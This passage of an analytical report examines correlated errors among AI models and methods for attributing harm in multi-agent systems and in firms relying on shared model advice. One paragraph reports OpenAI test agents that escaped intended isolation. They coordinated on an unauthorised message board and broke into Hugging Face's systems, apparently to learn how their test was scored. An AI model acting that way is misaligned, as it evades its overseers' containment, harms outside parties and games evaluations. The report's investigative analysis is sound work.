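Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, and independent judges would be expected to do that on less than one. Human annotators are not a perfect benchmark either, because their effective number was higher than the models' but still only between 4.0 and 5.8.

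Models do not always make similar mistakes. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most models' errors correlated at about 0.90 across 62 tasks, but those of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, correlated at only 0.12. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a contrary trend, in which more capable models make more similar mistakes and harder questions explain little of the pattern. Sixty-two tasks is a small sample, and the correlation evidently depends on the task. A firm should measure it on its own kind of decision before relying on a second model to check the first.

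### Pairs of models and whole markets

Most of these figures describe pairs of models, but an error that everyone shares involves all the models at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlation cannot determine how often all models fail together. To see why, suppose models A, B and C each answer four questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
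|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the first market | A and B | A and C | B and C | none |
| Wrong in the second market | A, B and C | A | B | C |

In both markets, every model gets two questions wrong, and every pair of models is wrong together on exactly one. Any measure based on pairs will therefore give the same result for both markets. In the first market, at least one model is right on every question, so firms that use different models will have different results to compare. In the second, all three models fail on question 1, so a firm that gets it wrong will find that every other firm did too.

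Chen measured shared errors across 67 models from 21 providers. On one set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Even so, pairwise correlations seem to understate how often all the models fail together, and these universal errors are also the hardest to detect.

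An error that nearly every model shares can be almost as hard to see as a universal one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of the questions in a legal test, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. But the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When most models made the same error, a user without the answer key would usually have taken the right answer for the mistake.

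### From test questions to real decisions

None of these tests shows that organisations make correlated decisions. On a benchmark, every model gets the same question with the same wording, and researchers know the right answer. In a firm, the model works with local data, a person may overrule it, and the resulting order also depends on budgets and warehouse space. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers give only a limited view of what models do. When Chen removed the multiple-choice options from a set of graduate-level science questions, the share that every model got wrong rose to 12.7%.

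In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for correlated errors in models and in the people who might consult them. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and their errors correlated at 0.77. Some of that correlation would arise without any shared bias, because Spiro defines an error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will always have identical errors.

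Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. People's forecasts did move towards those the models later gave, but after allowing for the general movement towards the truth, Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced them. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled and made more accurate forecasts than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

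*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used screening algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics, which assesses applicants by how they play online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received a rejection recommendation for all ten. If the recommendations had been independent, with the average rejection rate of about 42%, this would have happened to roughly one applicant in 6,000.

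That comparison is crude, because applicants differ in ability and positions differ in difficulty. Bommasani and colleagues also estimate that applicants would need 25 applications to bring the chance of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In an earlier study, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, and assuming independent decisions predicted the rate of universal rejection very accurately.

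The records show that decisions at different employers were correlated, but not that they were wrong, because Bommasani and colleagues did not measure how well applicants would have done the jobs. The employers also relied on the same game results as well as the same algorithm. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect many applications even if every employer had its own model.

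### A thousand extra failures

Suppose that firms place a million orders a year on one model's advice. If the model were unbiased, 20,000 of them would go wrong. Its bias raises the number to 21,000, and the extra 1,000 are about 4.8% of the failures.

Whether anyone could notice the excess depends on what else the orders share. If each order had an independent 2% chance of going wrong, the yearly total would vary by only about 140, and anyone who knew the usual figure would notice an increase of 1,000. But storms, strikes and slumps spoil many orders at once. If the results of any two orders correlate at just 0.001, the bracket in Kish's formula comes to about 1,001, and the yearly total varies by about 4,400. The extra 1,000 failures would then not stand out from the usual variation.

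Even if a careful comparison establishes the excess beyond doubt, we can't tell from the totals which 1,000 of the 21,000 failures would have been avoided. Marmot's study of civil servants illustrates how a cause can account for most of the deaths in a group without helping much to predict which members will die.

Firms that review failures one at a time may miss the harm completely. A reviewer who knows only the totals, and who names the most likely cause of each failure, will blame something other than the bias in all 21,000 cases. She will be right in 20,000 of them and wrong in 1,000, and a manager who reads her reports will conclude that the model has never caused a failure. An organisation that learns only from case reviews could make this mistake every year.

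### Why 4.8% may not be the chance in a given case

The excess share of 4.8% measures a difference between two totals. It equals the chance that the bias caused a particular failure only under certain conditions, because that chance depends on what would have happened to that one order without the bias.

One condition is that the bias never prevents a failure. Suppose an order counts as a failure if the firm runs short or if unsold goods spoil. A model that makes firms order late will cause shortages but also prevent some spoilage. If it causes 3,000 failures and prevents 2,000, the total rises from 20,000 to 21,000, and the excess share is still 4.8%. But the bias caused 3,000 of the 21,000 failures, or about 14%. Yearly totals would be the same if it had caused 1,000 and prevented none. So even when the comparison behind it is sound, the excess share is only a minimum for the share of failures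 that the bias caused.

The excess share also leaves out failures that the bias made worse but did not cause. In the invented supply chain, a firm that faces demand of 1,300 units runs short with or without the bias. It counts as one failure either way, so it adds nothing to the excess, even though the bias doubled its shortage.

Finally, an average can hide large differences between cases. In the table of steady and erratic firms, the bias accounts for almost every shortage at firms with steady demand but only about 64% of those at firms with erratic demand. Applying the overall figure of 74% to every firm would understate the share of shortages the bias caused at steady firms and overstate it at erratic ones, which matters wherever a claimant has to prove that the bias caused her own loss.

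Details about a single order can change the figure much more. In the supply-chain example, the bias determined whether the firm ran short when demand was 1,150 units, but not when it was 1,300. Someone who knows the demand, the reorder point and the true delivery time can therefore sometimes tell whether the bias made the difference for that order, even though the totals don't show this.

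## What records of AI-influenced decisions can reveal

An investigator can judge whether the model's error caused a particular shortage only if someone recorded the details of that order. Even with full records, she may not find a single decision that caused it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes three ways attribution fails when AI agents act together: the records are missing, nobody can identify a decisive step, or the cause of the harm is spread across many actions. The four firms could run into all three.

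### What a usable record holds

Suppose the retailer's log shows only that it reordered at 1,100 units. The planner may have relied on a nine-day forecast and added her usual buffer of 200 (9 × 100 + 200). Or she may have had a correct ten-day forecast and kept a buffer of only 100 to save on storage (10 × 100 + 100). The order and the shortages would be the same, but in one case the firm needs a better forecast and in the other a bigger buffer. To tell the two apart, it has to record how each order came about:

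- the version of the model, and any other software between the model and the planner;
- the inputs, such as recent sales, past delivery dates and the instructions the model received;
- the advice exactly as the model gave it;
- what the planner did with the advice, including any change she made and her reason;
- links to the later decisions that relied on this one, and the date the goods arrived.

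Records should also cover software other than the model, because that software causes many of the errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed research and working practice on AI systems that write software, and found that many apparent model failures begin in the system around the model. An investigator who sees only the model's answers might blame the model for an error caused by an out-of-date sales file.

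Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much a record of each agent's inputs helps in tracing failures. They collected 220 failed runs from three AI agent systems that answered research questions or repaired software, and recorded everything each agent received and produced. An AI investigator then looked for the agent and the step responsible for each failure. With the full record, it named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. With only the agents' outputs, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Removing the inputs alone lowered accuracy more than removing the description of the system. Letting the investigator rerun the system from a suspect step raised its accuracy on steps to 33%.

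Those records were easy to collect because every message between the agents and their models went through software that could copy it. A planner who reads a forecast on one screen and types an order into another leaves no such record unless her firm asks her to keep one.

A record may also need to cover what people knew. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want evidence of what each party knew, or should reasonably have known, before the harm occurred. They would judge this by what a well-informed person in the same role should have anticipated, so that nobody benefits from keeping poor records. For the model's supplier, the relevant evidence would include its own accuracy tests and any customer complaints about late deliveries.

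### Four complete records with nothing wrong in them

Suppose the four firms keep all of this. The table shows one order from each.

| Firm | Delivery forecast | Reorder point | Goods arrived after | Demand during the wait | Units short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 9 days | 1,100 | 10 days | 980 | 0 |
| Wholesaler | 9 days | 1,100 | 11 days | 1,140 | 40 |
| Distributor | 9 days | 1,100 | 9 days | 930 | 0 |
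| Retailer | 9 days | 1,150 (planner added 50) | 10 days | 1,190 | 40 |

Every order looks reasonable. No forecast was off by more than two days, and one was exact. Each reorder point follows correctly from the forecast, and the retailer's planner added her own margin. An investigator would attribute the wholesaler's shortage to a late lorry and the retailer's to strong sales. Both explanations are true, but a correct forecast would have raised each reorder point by 100 units, and neither firm would have run short.

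The only sign of the error is that the four deliveries took ten days on average, against a forecast of nine. Four deliveries are barely enough to tell a one-day error from ordinary variation. Each firm's own records are complete, but they don't include the other three firms' arrival dates, which it would need to detect the error.

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by how much governance the parties share. One organisation may control every agent, several may work under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. A single organisation has less control in each successive case. Any of the four firms can tell its own staff to keep better records, but it needs an agreement to see anyone else's.

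### Finding the step where a task went wrong

Developers face a smaller version of this problem when a team of AI agents fails at a task. All the records are in one place, but there may be a hundred steps to read. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could do the reading. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed attempts to answer real-world questions. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled for each question, and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

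For each log, the model has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts worked out the answers in about 84 hours. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

GPT-4o looked for the mistake in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent that made the mistake, at 53.5%, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Reading step by step worked best for finding the step where the mistake happened, at only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. All three methods got worse as the logs got longer, and on the longest logs they almost never found the step.

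Later results are much better, though still well short of reliable:

| Method | Right step, hand-designed team | Right step, algorithm-assembled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o reading step by step, 2025 | 9% | 15% |
| GPT-4o tracing how errors spread, 2026 | 33% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a simple prompt, 2026 | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a simple prompt, 2026 | 36% | 52% |

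The third row comes from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). The method starts from the wrong final answer and traces back through the steps that supplied information for it. It then works forwards, marking where a mistake entered, where later steps passed it on and where it was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four suspect steps, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have made the task succeed. These judgements are informed guesses because the model does not rerun anything.

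Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, got similar results from newer models without an elaborate method. They conclude that large commercial models do only modestly better than small ones on the hand-designed team's logs, but their own figures suggest a bigger gap. The five commercial models found the right step in 25% to 39% of those logs, and the seven small open models in 0% to 11%. However, these percentages fit a test set of only 28 such logs. If that is right, the best model scored 11 out of 28, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%.

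Some recent scores are far higher because the researchers planted the errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro as containing 12,326 failures, each made by inserting a mistake into a successful run and kept only if the outcome changed, so the faulty step is known for certain. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that step in 90.9% of the text-based cases with a fairly simple program that learns which words and fragments of text tend to appear in faulty steps. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent cases because existing methods already solve nearly all of them.

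The same program found the right step in 27.1% of the natural failures collected by Chen and colleagues. Natural failures are harder partly because they are longer, with about 27 records to choose from, compared with about six in a planted failure. Planted mistakes may also leave traces in the wording that natural ones don't. A company that reads of 90% accuracy should therefore ask whether the failures were planted or natural before it relies on the tool to diagnose its own failures.

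### When experts disagree about the decisive step

Even a perfect tool would need a definition of the decisive step, and researchers use different ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step whose correction would have avoided the failure from the step where things first went wrong. When one agent makes a mistake that another agent was supposed to catch, Chen and colleagues blame the agent that failed to catch it, because the task was still recoverable until then.

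In the supply chain, an investigator would reach different answers under these rules. Under a rule that looks for where the trouble began, the investigator would blame the supplier, which trained the model. Under the rule about roles, the investigator would blame the retailer's planner for not comparing forecasts with arrival dates if that was her job, and would blame the forecast if it was nobody's job.

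Sometimes no single step is decisive. For example, if a builder cancels when either of two firms is short, and both are, correcting one shortage would not prevent the cancellation. The definition in Who&When avoids this difficulty by assuming that once someone corrects a mistake, the later steps also go right. The earlier shortage then counts as decisive only because it came first.

Experts who look at the same failure also disagree. When Chen and colleagues had people label the same failures independently, agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes that each failure has one correct attribution. Its benchmark accepts several expert views of each case, and language models do much better on it when researchers ask them repeatedly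 and collect the range of answers. Accepting several views is a fair way to test whether a model's suggestions are sensible, but it is less help to someone who has to decide which firm pays.

### Triage and verdict

These tools are useful for deciding what to examine first. Deciding who was responsible requires much stronger evidence, because a mistake harms whoever is wrongly blamed.

Suppose the model's bias caused 48 of 1,000 failed orders. A tool flags the forecast as the cause in 60% of those 48 and, wrongly, in 10% of the other 952. It flags about 124 orders, of which 29 are right. This is a great help to an engineer deciding where to look, because nearly one in four flagged orders involves the bias, compared with one in twenty of all failures. But if the firm sent the supplier a claim for each flagged order, about three out of four claims would be wrong.

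The tools also do better when they don't have to be exact. When GPT-4o read whole logs from Magentic-One, it seldom found the right step, but it came within five steps of it 43% of the time. Although all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods were often wrong about individual logs, they correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors overall, because mistakes about single logs partly cancel out in a total.

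Such a total might be the best use of the four firms' records. If a tool examined several hundred shortages and repeatedly traced them to the delivery forecast, someone would have a reason to test the forecast. But the tool may share the model's error. If it runs on the same underlying model and also predicts that deliveries will take nine days, it will tend to find no fault with the forecast, and examining more cases won't correct the error.

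### Grading responsibility with Audita

Anyone judging who was responsible for an outcome has to assume that the parties will dispute the records. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system for teams of AI agents and robots that makes the records hard to dispute. Every participant signs each message, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it commits to bring about. If the retailer's order lists the model's forecast, nobody has to guess whether the planner relied on it. At regular intervals, the system seals the messages with a cryptographic fingerprint so anyone can detect later changes.

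When something goes wrong, Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of messages that, had they been different, would have prevented the harm. To test this, it may hold some other messages fixed as they actually were. Each participant in the set gets a grade:

responsibility = 1 / (messages changed + messages held fixed)

In the builder's case, the sale goes ahead only if both firms' orders change, so each firm scores 1/2. If ten firms had been short, and any one shortage was enough to lose the sale, each would score 1/10. If the sale is lost only when both firms are short, changing either order is enough to save it, so each firm scores 1. Unlike Shapley values, these scores measure how close a participant came to making the difference, and they need not add up to a fixed total. Audita also reruns the events with the change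 made and drops any cause that fails this check.

An auditor could grade the supplier's responsibility only if its forecasts were in the record. Suppose the supplier had signed the forecasts it sent to both firms in the builder's case. Correcting both would have saved the sale, so an auditor who treats them as a single act would give the supplier a grade of 1, compared with 1/2 for each firm. If each firm keeps a separate record, or the planners read the forecasts on a website outside the system, the auditor will see two firms that share the responsibility and will not trace the forecasts to the model.

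Audita separates causing harm from being at fault. Its report covers what duty each participant had, whether they breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and what the outcome cost. Planners who followed a forecast as their procedures require breached no duty. The supplier breached one only if someone had set a standard for its forecasts in advance, such as being accurate to within half a day on average. Without such a standard, a correct audit could still find nobody at fault.

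Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, where its errors in assigning responsibility were about a third of those of a standard AI judge. They also tested it on a benchmark of incidents they had modelled on public records of robot accidents. Audita recovered exactly the responsibility they had built into each incident and blamed nobody for genuine accidents, whereas AI judges always blamed someone. These results are good evidence that the calculation works when the structure of an incident is clear, but much weaker evidence that it would work in a commercial dispute where the parties disagree about that structure.

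The guarantees also rest on demanding assumptions: the auditor can rerun the system exactly, all influence passes through the recorded channel, and nobody has stolen a signing key. If a commercial model gives varying answers, rerunning it provides only statistical evidence. Du and Chen offer the result as an input to human and legal judgement, and point out that "Audita audits the event, not the model". Finding a shared bias would require comparing many audited events.

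### When no single decision did the harm

When causation is diffuse, investigators can have complete records and a sound method and still find no culprit. Reid and colleagues hold that such harm belongs only to the set of agents as a whole, which makes sense when the agents decided independently. If a hundred firms separately choose Monday for their deliveries and the lorries block the depot, no firm's choice matters much and nobody else made the choices for them.

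The claim is too strong when the agents share a model. Correcting the model for every firm would have prevented the builder's loss, so the harm has a narrower cause than the whole set of orders, even though no single order was decisive. Investigators who conclude only that all the orders together caused the loss will miss the one repair that would work.

A shared model can also cause harm without making an error. Suppose all hundred firms chose Monday because the same model correctly forecast that it would be the quietest day, and a queue formed. The advice was right for any firm acting alone, so checking the forecasts won't reveal a mistake. The model is still a cause of the queue, because its supplier could have prevented it by spreading the recommendations over the week. The fault lies in giving every firm the same advice, and a single firm's record may not show that the others received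 it too.

The choice of parties matters as much as the choice of method. Hu and colleagues, who call for better evidence about what each party knew, measure a party's contribution with a removal score based on the chance of harm. That score is zero for both firms in the builder's case. Their scheme then assigns the leftover responsibility to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or monitoring. But if the supplier is counted as a party, its contribution accounts for the whole loss, and there may be no responsibility left for the institutions.

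In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI soon found that its agents were likely responsible, and in August METR published a brief independent investigation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. These records gave METR evidence of how the agents worked together as well as of what they did.

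METR judged that the common motive for the attack was most likely to find out how the test scored its participants, more than to steal the answers. METR's caution is sensible because records of behaviour show what agents did more reliably than why they did it.

A common motive also doesn't establish a common cause. The agents may have behaved alike because of tendencies in the model, because they all faced the same test, or because they read one another's messages. The order of the messages could show an idea spreading from a few agents to the rest. To separate the model's effect from the test's, investigators would need to know how a different model behaved under the same conditions.

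### Tracing a bias back to training

Once investigators have traced harm to the model, its supplier still has to find out where the error came from. Developers build models in stages, usually starting with general training and then adapting the model with more specialised data. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) ask how a model would have behaved without the updates from one stage. They call this accountability attribution.

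Training the model again without that stage would answer the question directly but take a lot of compute, so their method estimates the answer from the original training run. For each update in the stage, it calculates how later updates would have enlarged or shrunk the change that update made to the model, then works out the effect on the finished model's behaviour. It then adds up these effects.

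An invented model with a single number in it shows the calculation. The number is its delivery forecast, which starts at ten days, and each update moves it halfway towards the latest data. In one stage the supplier trains it on rush orders that took six days, so the forecast falls from ten to eight. In the next, the supplier trains it on ordinary orders that took ten days, and the forecast rises from eight to nine. The rush orders changed the forecast by −2, and the later update halved that change:

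effect of the rush orders = −2 × (1 − 0.5) = −1 day

The forecast would have stayed at ten without the rush orders, so the answer is exact. The supplier would learn that the rush orders caused the missing day and that the later stage partly undid their effect. In a real model, with millions or billions of numbers, how later updates shrink or enlarge a change depends on the model's state at the time, so the method gives only an approximation.

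In experiments on image classification and toxic text detection, the method identified stages that had taught models spurious correlations, which are patterns that happen to fit the training data but don't reflect the real task. It also identified stages that helped models handle new kinds of data and stages in which mislabelled examples had done harm. The mathematics assumes that models are trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so a supplier that uses a different procedure would have to adapt it.

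Redundant causes are a problem here, as they are among firms. If two stages each trained the model on enough rush orders to produce a nine-day forecast on its own, leaving out either one would barely change the forecast, so both would look harmless. Adding up the estimated effects of separate updates can also miss interactions between them.

In practice, only the supplier can do the calculation, because it requires the full training history. The supplier also has to choose how to measure the model's behaviour. If the supplier scored forecasts against the delivery dates customers planned for, the nine-day forecast would look perfect, because customers had planned for nine days on the model's advice. The calculation would then credit the rush orders with making the model more accurate.

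## How comparisons can expose a shared bias

The supplier could trace the missing day to its rush orders only because somebody had noticed that a day was missing. Firms that all follow the same forecast are unlikely to notice a bias in it by comparing themselves with one another. To learn how the advice affects their results, they need to see what happens with different advice or none. Firms can create that variation deliberately, and sometimes it arises by accident.

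### Tossing a coin over the advice

Suppose the retailer's software tosses a coin for each order and shows the planner the model's forecast only if the coin lands heads. The season, the weather and the planner's mood don't affect the coin, so over many orders the two groups should differ only in whether she saw the forecast. The difference in shortages between the groups estimates the effect of showing the forecast, counting the orders where she saw it but ignored it.

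This comparison is between the model and the planner's own habit, which may be worse, so it does not measure the harm from the bias. To isolate the error, the software could randomly give the planner either the model's forecast or the same forecast plus one day. The planner would get advice on every order, and only the suspected error would vary. The firm would have to count storage costs as well as shortages, because an extra day reduces shortages even when the original forecast is right.

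Planners' memory can bias the comparison in either version. A planner who read "nine days" on Monday will remember it on Tuesday, when the screen shows no forecast, so the two groups of orders will look more alike than they should. The firm could assign each planner to only one group, but then it would be comparing fewer units, and planners who share an office would probably share the forecast too.

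### Adoption, switching and new versions

Firms seldom decide at random whether to adopt a model, but they do adopt at different dates. An investigator can compare how shortages changed at firms that adopted this year with how they changed over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted. This staggered adoption design estimates the model's effect on the firms that chose it. It assumes that, without the model, shortages would have changed by the same amount in both groups, which is false if firms buy forecasting software because their deliveries are already getting worse. The comparison is also no longer possible once every firm has adopted.

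When some firms switch from one model to another, an investigator can compare their change in results with that of firms that stayed. This comparison measures only the difference between the two models, so an error that both make will cancel out. Timing is also a problem, because a firm usually changes supplier after a bad run, when its results would probably have improved anyway.

A new version of the same model allows a similar comparison with more precise dates. But if the supplier updates every customer on the same day, the only possible comparison is before and after the update, and the effects of a port strike that week will look like a fault in the new version. The supplier could avoid this by updating a randomly chosen half of its customers a month early. Planners used to adjusting the old forecast may still distort the result at first.

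### Outages and bans

An outage cuts off all of a model's users at a time they did not choose. Investigators can compare users with non-users during the outage, or the same users just before and after it. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. In a working paper that year, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose, so after a few days the ban no longer fully cut off access.

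Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao used ChatGPT outages to study investors. They found that share trading fell during the outages, and fell more for companies with recent news.

Both studies are good evidence that people relied on the service, but neither measures whether its advice was right. Lost output is easy to see within hours, whereas a biased delivery forecast causes shortages about ten days later. During a one-day outage, the retailer's planner would probably use the last forecast she remembered, so the error would continue even without the model. An outage may also take down other software on the same servers, such as the ordering system.

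### Replaying old orders

The easiest comparison uses decisions firms have already made. The retailer could take 2,000 past orders, give another model the information available at the time, and compare both models' forecasts with the actual arrival dates. If the old model forecast an average of nine days, the other model forecast ten, and the lorries took ten, the firm has found the error without changing any orders.

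Replay works well for delivery times because a forecast hardly affects how long one lorry takes. Replaying the consequences is harder. To calculate whether a better forecast would have prevented a past shortage, the firm has to assume that the planner would have accepted it and that suppliers could have met the earlier order. The firm also can't tell from old records whether the factory would have fallen behind and deliveries would have slowed if every firm had ordered earlier.

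The replacement model may have been trained on the deliveries used to test it, which would make it look better than it is. If the firm compares the two models only with each other, it will also miss any error they share. Some decisions, such as a lender's refusals, have no outcome to check against.

Firms can also compare models on live decisions. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes shadow evaluation, in which a company runs two models on the same live inputs but shows users only the current model's answer. Because the inputs are the same, differences between cases largely cancel. Like replay, this method compares the models' advice but not what people would have done with it.

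### Correcting one firm or the whole chain

Suppose the supplier wants to know how much its error costs the retailer, so it corrects the retailer's forecast and leaves the other firms alone. The distributor will still run short on about 16% of its own deliveries, against about 2% with a correct forecast. Suppose that each shortage there delays the retailer's next delivery by two days, and ignore the firms further up the chain. If demand varies as before, the retailer's average shortage per delivery is:

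| | Distributor follows the biased forecast | Distributor has a correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer follows the biased forecast | 25 units | 11 units |
| Retailer has a correct forecast | 8 units | 2 units |

Correcting the retailer's forecast alone cuts its shortage from 25 units to 8. This reduction of 17 is the direct effect while the distributor's forecast is still biased. Correcting both forecasts cuts the shortage to 2, a total effect of 23, so a trial that corrected only the retailer's would miss about a quarter of the harm. The direct effect also depends on when the supplier runs the trial. If the distributor already had a correct forecast, correcting the retailer's would reduce the shortage by only 9 units.

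Sometimes a trial in one firm finds nothing at all, as it would in the builder's case, where either shortage loses the sale.

A trial can also exaggerate the benefit. Suppose two shops buy from the same distributor and only one gets the correct forecast. That shop orders a day earlier and, when stock is scarce, buys all the distributor's stock before the other shop orders. The second shop then has more shortages, which widens the gap between the shops and makes the correction look more helpful than it is. Statisticians call this interference, because one unit's treatment changes another's outcome.

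To measure the total effect, the supplier has to randomize whole chains. Suppose it has 40 similar chains and corrects all four firms' forecasts in 20 of them, chosen at random. Each firm receives about 36 deliveries a year, so each group of 20 chains supplies 2,880. But the same storms and factory delays affect many deliveries in a chain. If the results within a chain correlate at 0.05, its 144 deliveries carry as much information as about 18 independent ones, so each group has the equivalent of about 350 independent deliveries.

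That is enough if the supplier counts units short, which required around 100 deliveries per group in the earlier calculation, but far too few if it compares total sales, which required 2,800. Because of that correlation, more deliveries from the same 40 chains would barely help.

Chains also overlap. If one wholesaler serves ten of them, the supplier has to treat all ten as a single unit. That might leave it with four units instead of 40. It could then switch each unit between the old forecast and the corrected one every few months, but it would have to ignore data from the first weeks after each switch, while firms built up or ran down their stock.

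### What happened to rents when landlords adopted the same software

Landlords in the United States have provided a large real-world comparison of this kind. RealPage's YieldStar program and a rival, Lease Rent Options (LRO), recommend rents for apartments. Many property management companies adopted one of them, starting in different years, and managers reportedly accept the recommended rent 80% to 90% of the time.

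In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) studied buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. Their data recorded rents and occupancy once a year and covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments by 2019. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which companies used the pricing software and when each company started. The share of apartments in buildings that used it grew from 2% in 2006 to 17% in 2010 and 34% in 2019.

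Buildings with the software charged roughly a quarter more than those without, but that gap is weak evidence of its effect because the buildings with it were also about 15 years newer on average, and 83% had a pool, compared with 64% of the others. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared rent changes at buildings that adopted the software with those at buildings that never did, within the same city and the same quarter of its rent range.

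They expected that the software might help landlords react faster to the market, recommend the rents that maximise its users' combined profit as if they were coordinating, or both. If it helped landlords react faster, adopters would cut rents sooner in a slump and raise them sooner in a boom. If it maximised combined profit, adopters would charge more at all times. Adopters would charge more in a boom in either case, so the recession of 2008 to 2010 was more informative.

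| Year | Effect on adopters' rents, main method | Standard regression | Method based on adoption in other cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | −4% | −4% | −16% |
| 2012 | +1% | 0% | −2% |
| 2015 | +3% | +3% | +4% |
| 2018 | +2% | +2% | +4% |

In 2009, adopters cut their rents relative to other buildings, which is good evidence that the software made pricing more responsive. The size of the cut is less certain, because the estimate in the last column is four times as large as the main method's. The last column uses a method that predicts whether a building used the software from how common it was in the other cities where the building's management company worked. This guards against bias if companies adopted because of changes in the local market. Evidence that adopters also filled more apartments that year is weak, because the main method estimated a gain of 0.4 percentage points, which is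 statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The software's effect depended heavily on when a building adopted it. Buildings that adopted in 2008 and 2009 charged less than comparable buildings in the years just after adoption, while those that adopted in 2010 and 2011 charged more throughout. An investigator with data on only one of these groups would have confidently drawn the wrong general lesson. Averaging the main method's estimates over all 13 years gives an effect of about 0.6%, which would suggest that the software hardly mattered.

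### Was it coordination?

Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by measuring how adopters' rents and occupancy changed as more of their neighbours used the same program. Faster reactions should move rents and occupancy in the same direction, but coordination should raise rents and leave more apartments empty. When YieldStar's share of apartments in a small neighbourhood rose by 10 percentage points, YieldStar buildings there charged about 0.4% more and their occupancy fell by about 0.4 points. For LRO, rents rose by 0.7% and occupancy fell by 0.6 points. The spread of one program had no clear effect on buildings in the same neighbourhood that used the other.

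This pattern could also arise if costs rose where the software spread. For a stronger test, the researchers estimated how renters in ten cities choose apartments. A typical building that alone raised its rent by 1% would lose about 3% of its demand. If all the buildings in the data raised their rents by 1%, they would lose only about 1.3%, because many renters who leave one building move to another. Landlords who act together can therefore charge more than landlords who compete.

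Each theory of how landlords behave implies a profit margin for each building, and subtracting that margin from the rent gives the building's cost. If the theory is right, unexplained differences in cost should be unrelated to how many close rivals the building has. By this test, prices from 2009 to 2017 were more consistent with users of the same program pricing for joint profit than with competition. There was no significant evidence of coordination between the two programs.

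Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 a month, or 1.4%, to the average adopter's rent in 2019. Across 4.2 million apartments, that is about $105 million a month. They report this as $1.5 billion a year, although twelve months at that rate come to about $1.26 billion. They regard the estimate as a lower bound because it leaves out interference. When adopters raise their rents, landlords without the software can raise theirs too, so the comparison group is also affected.

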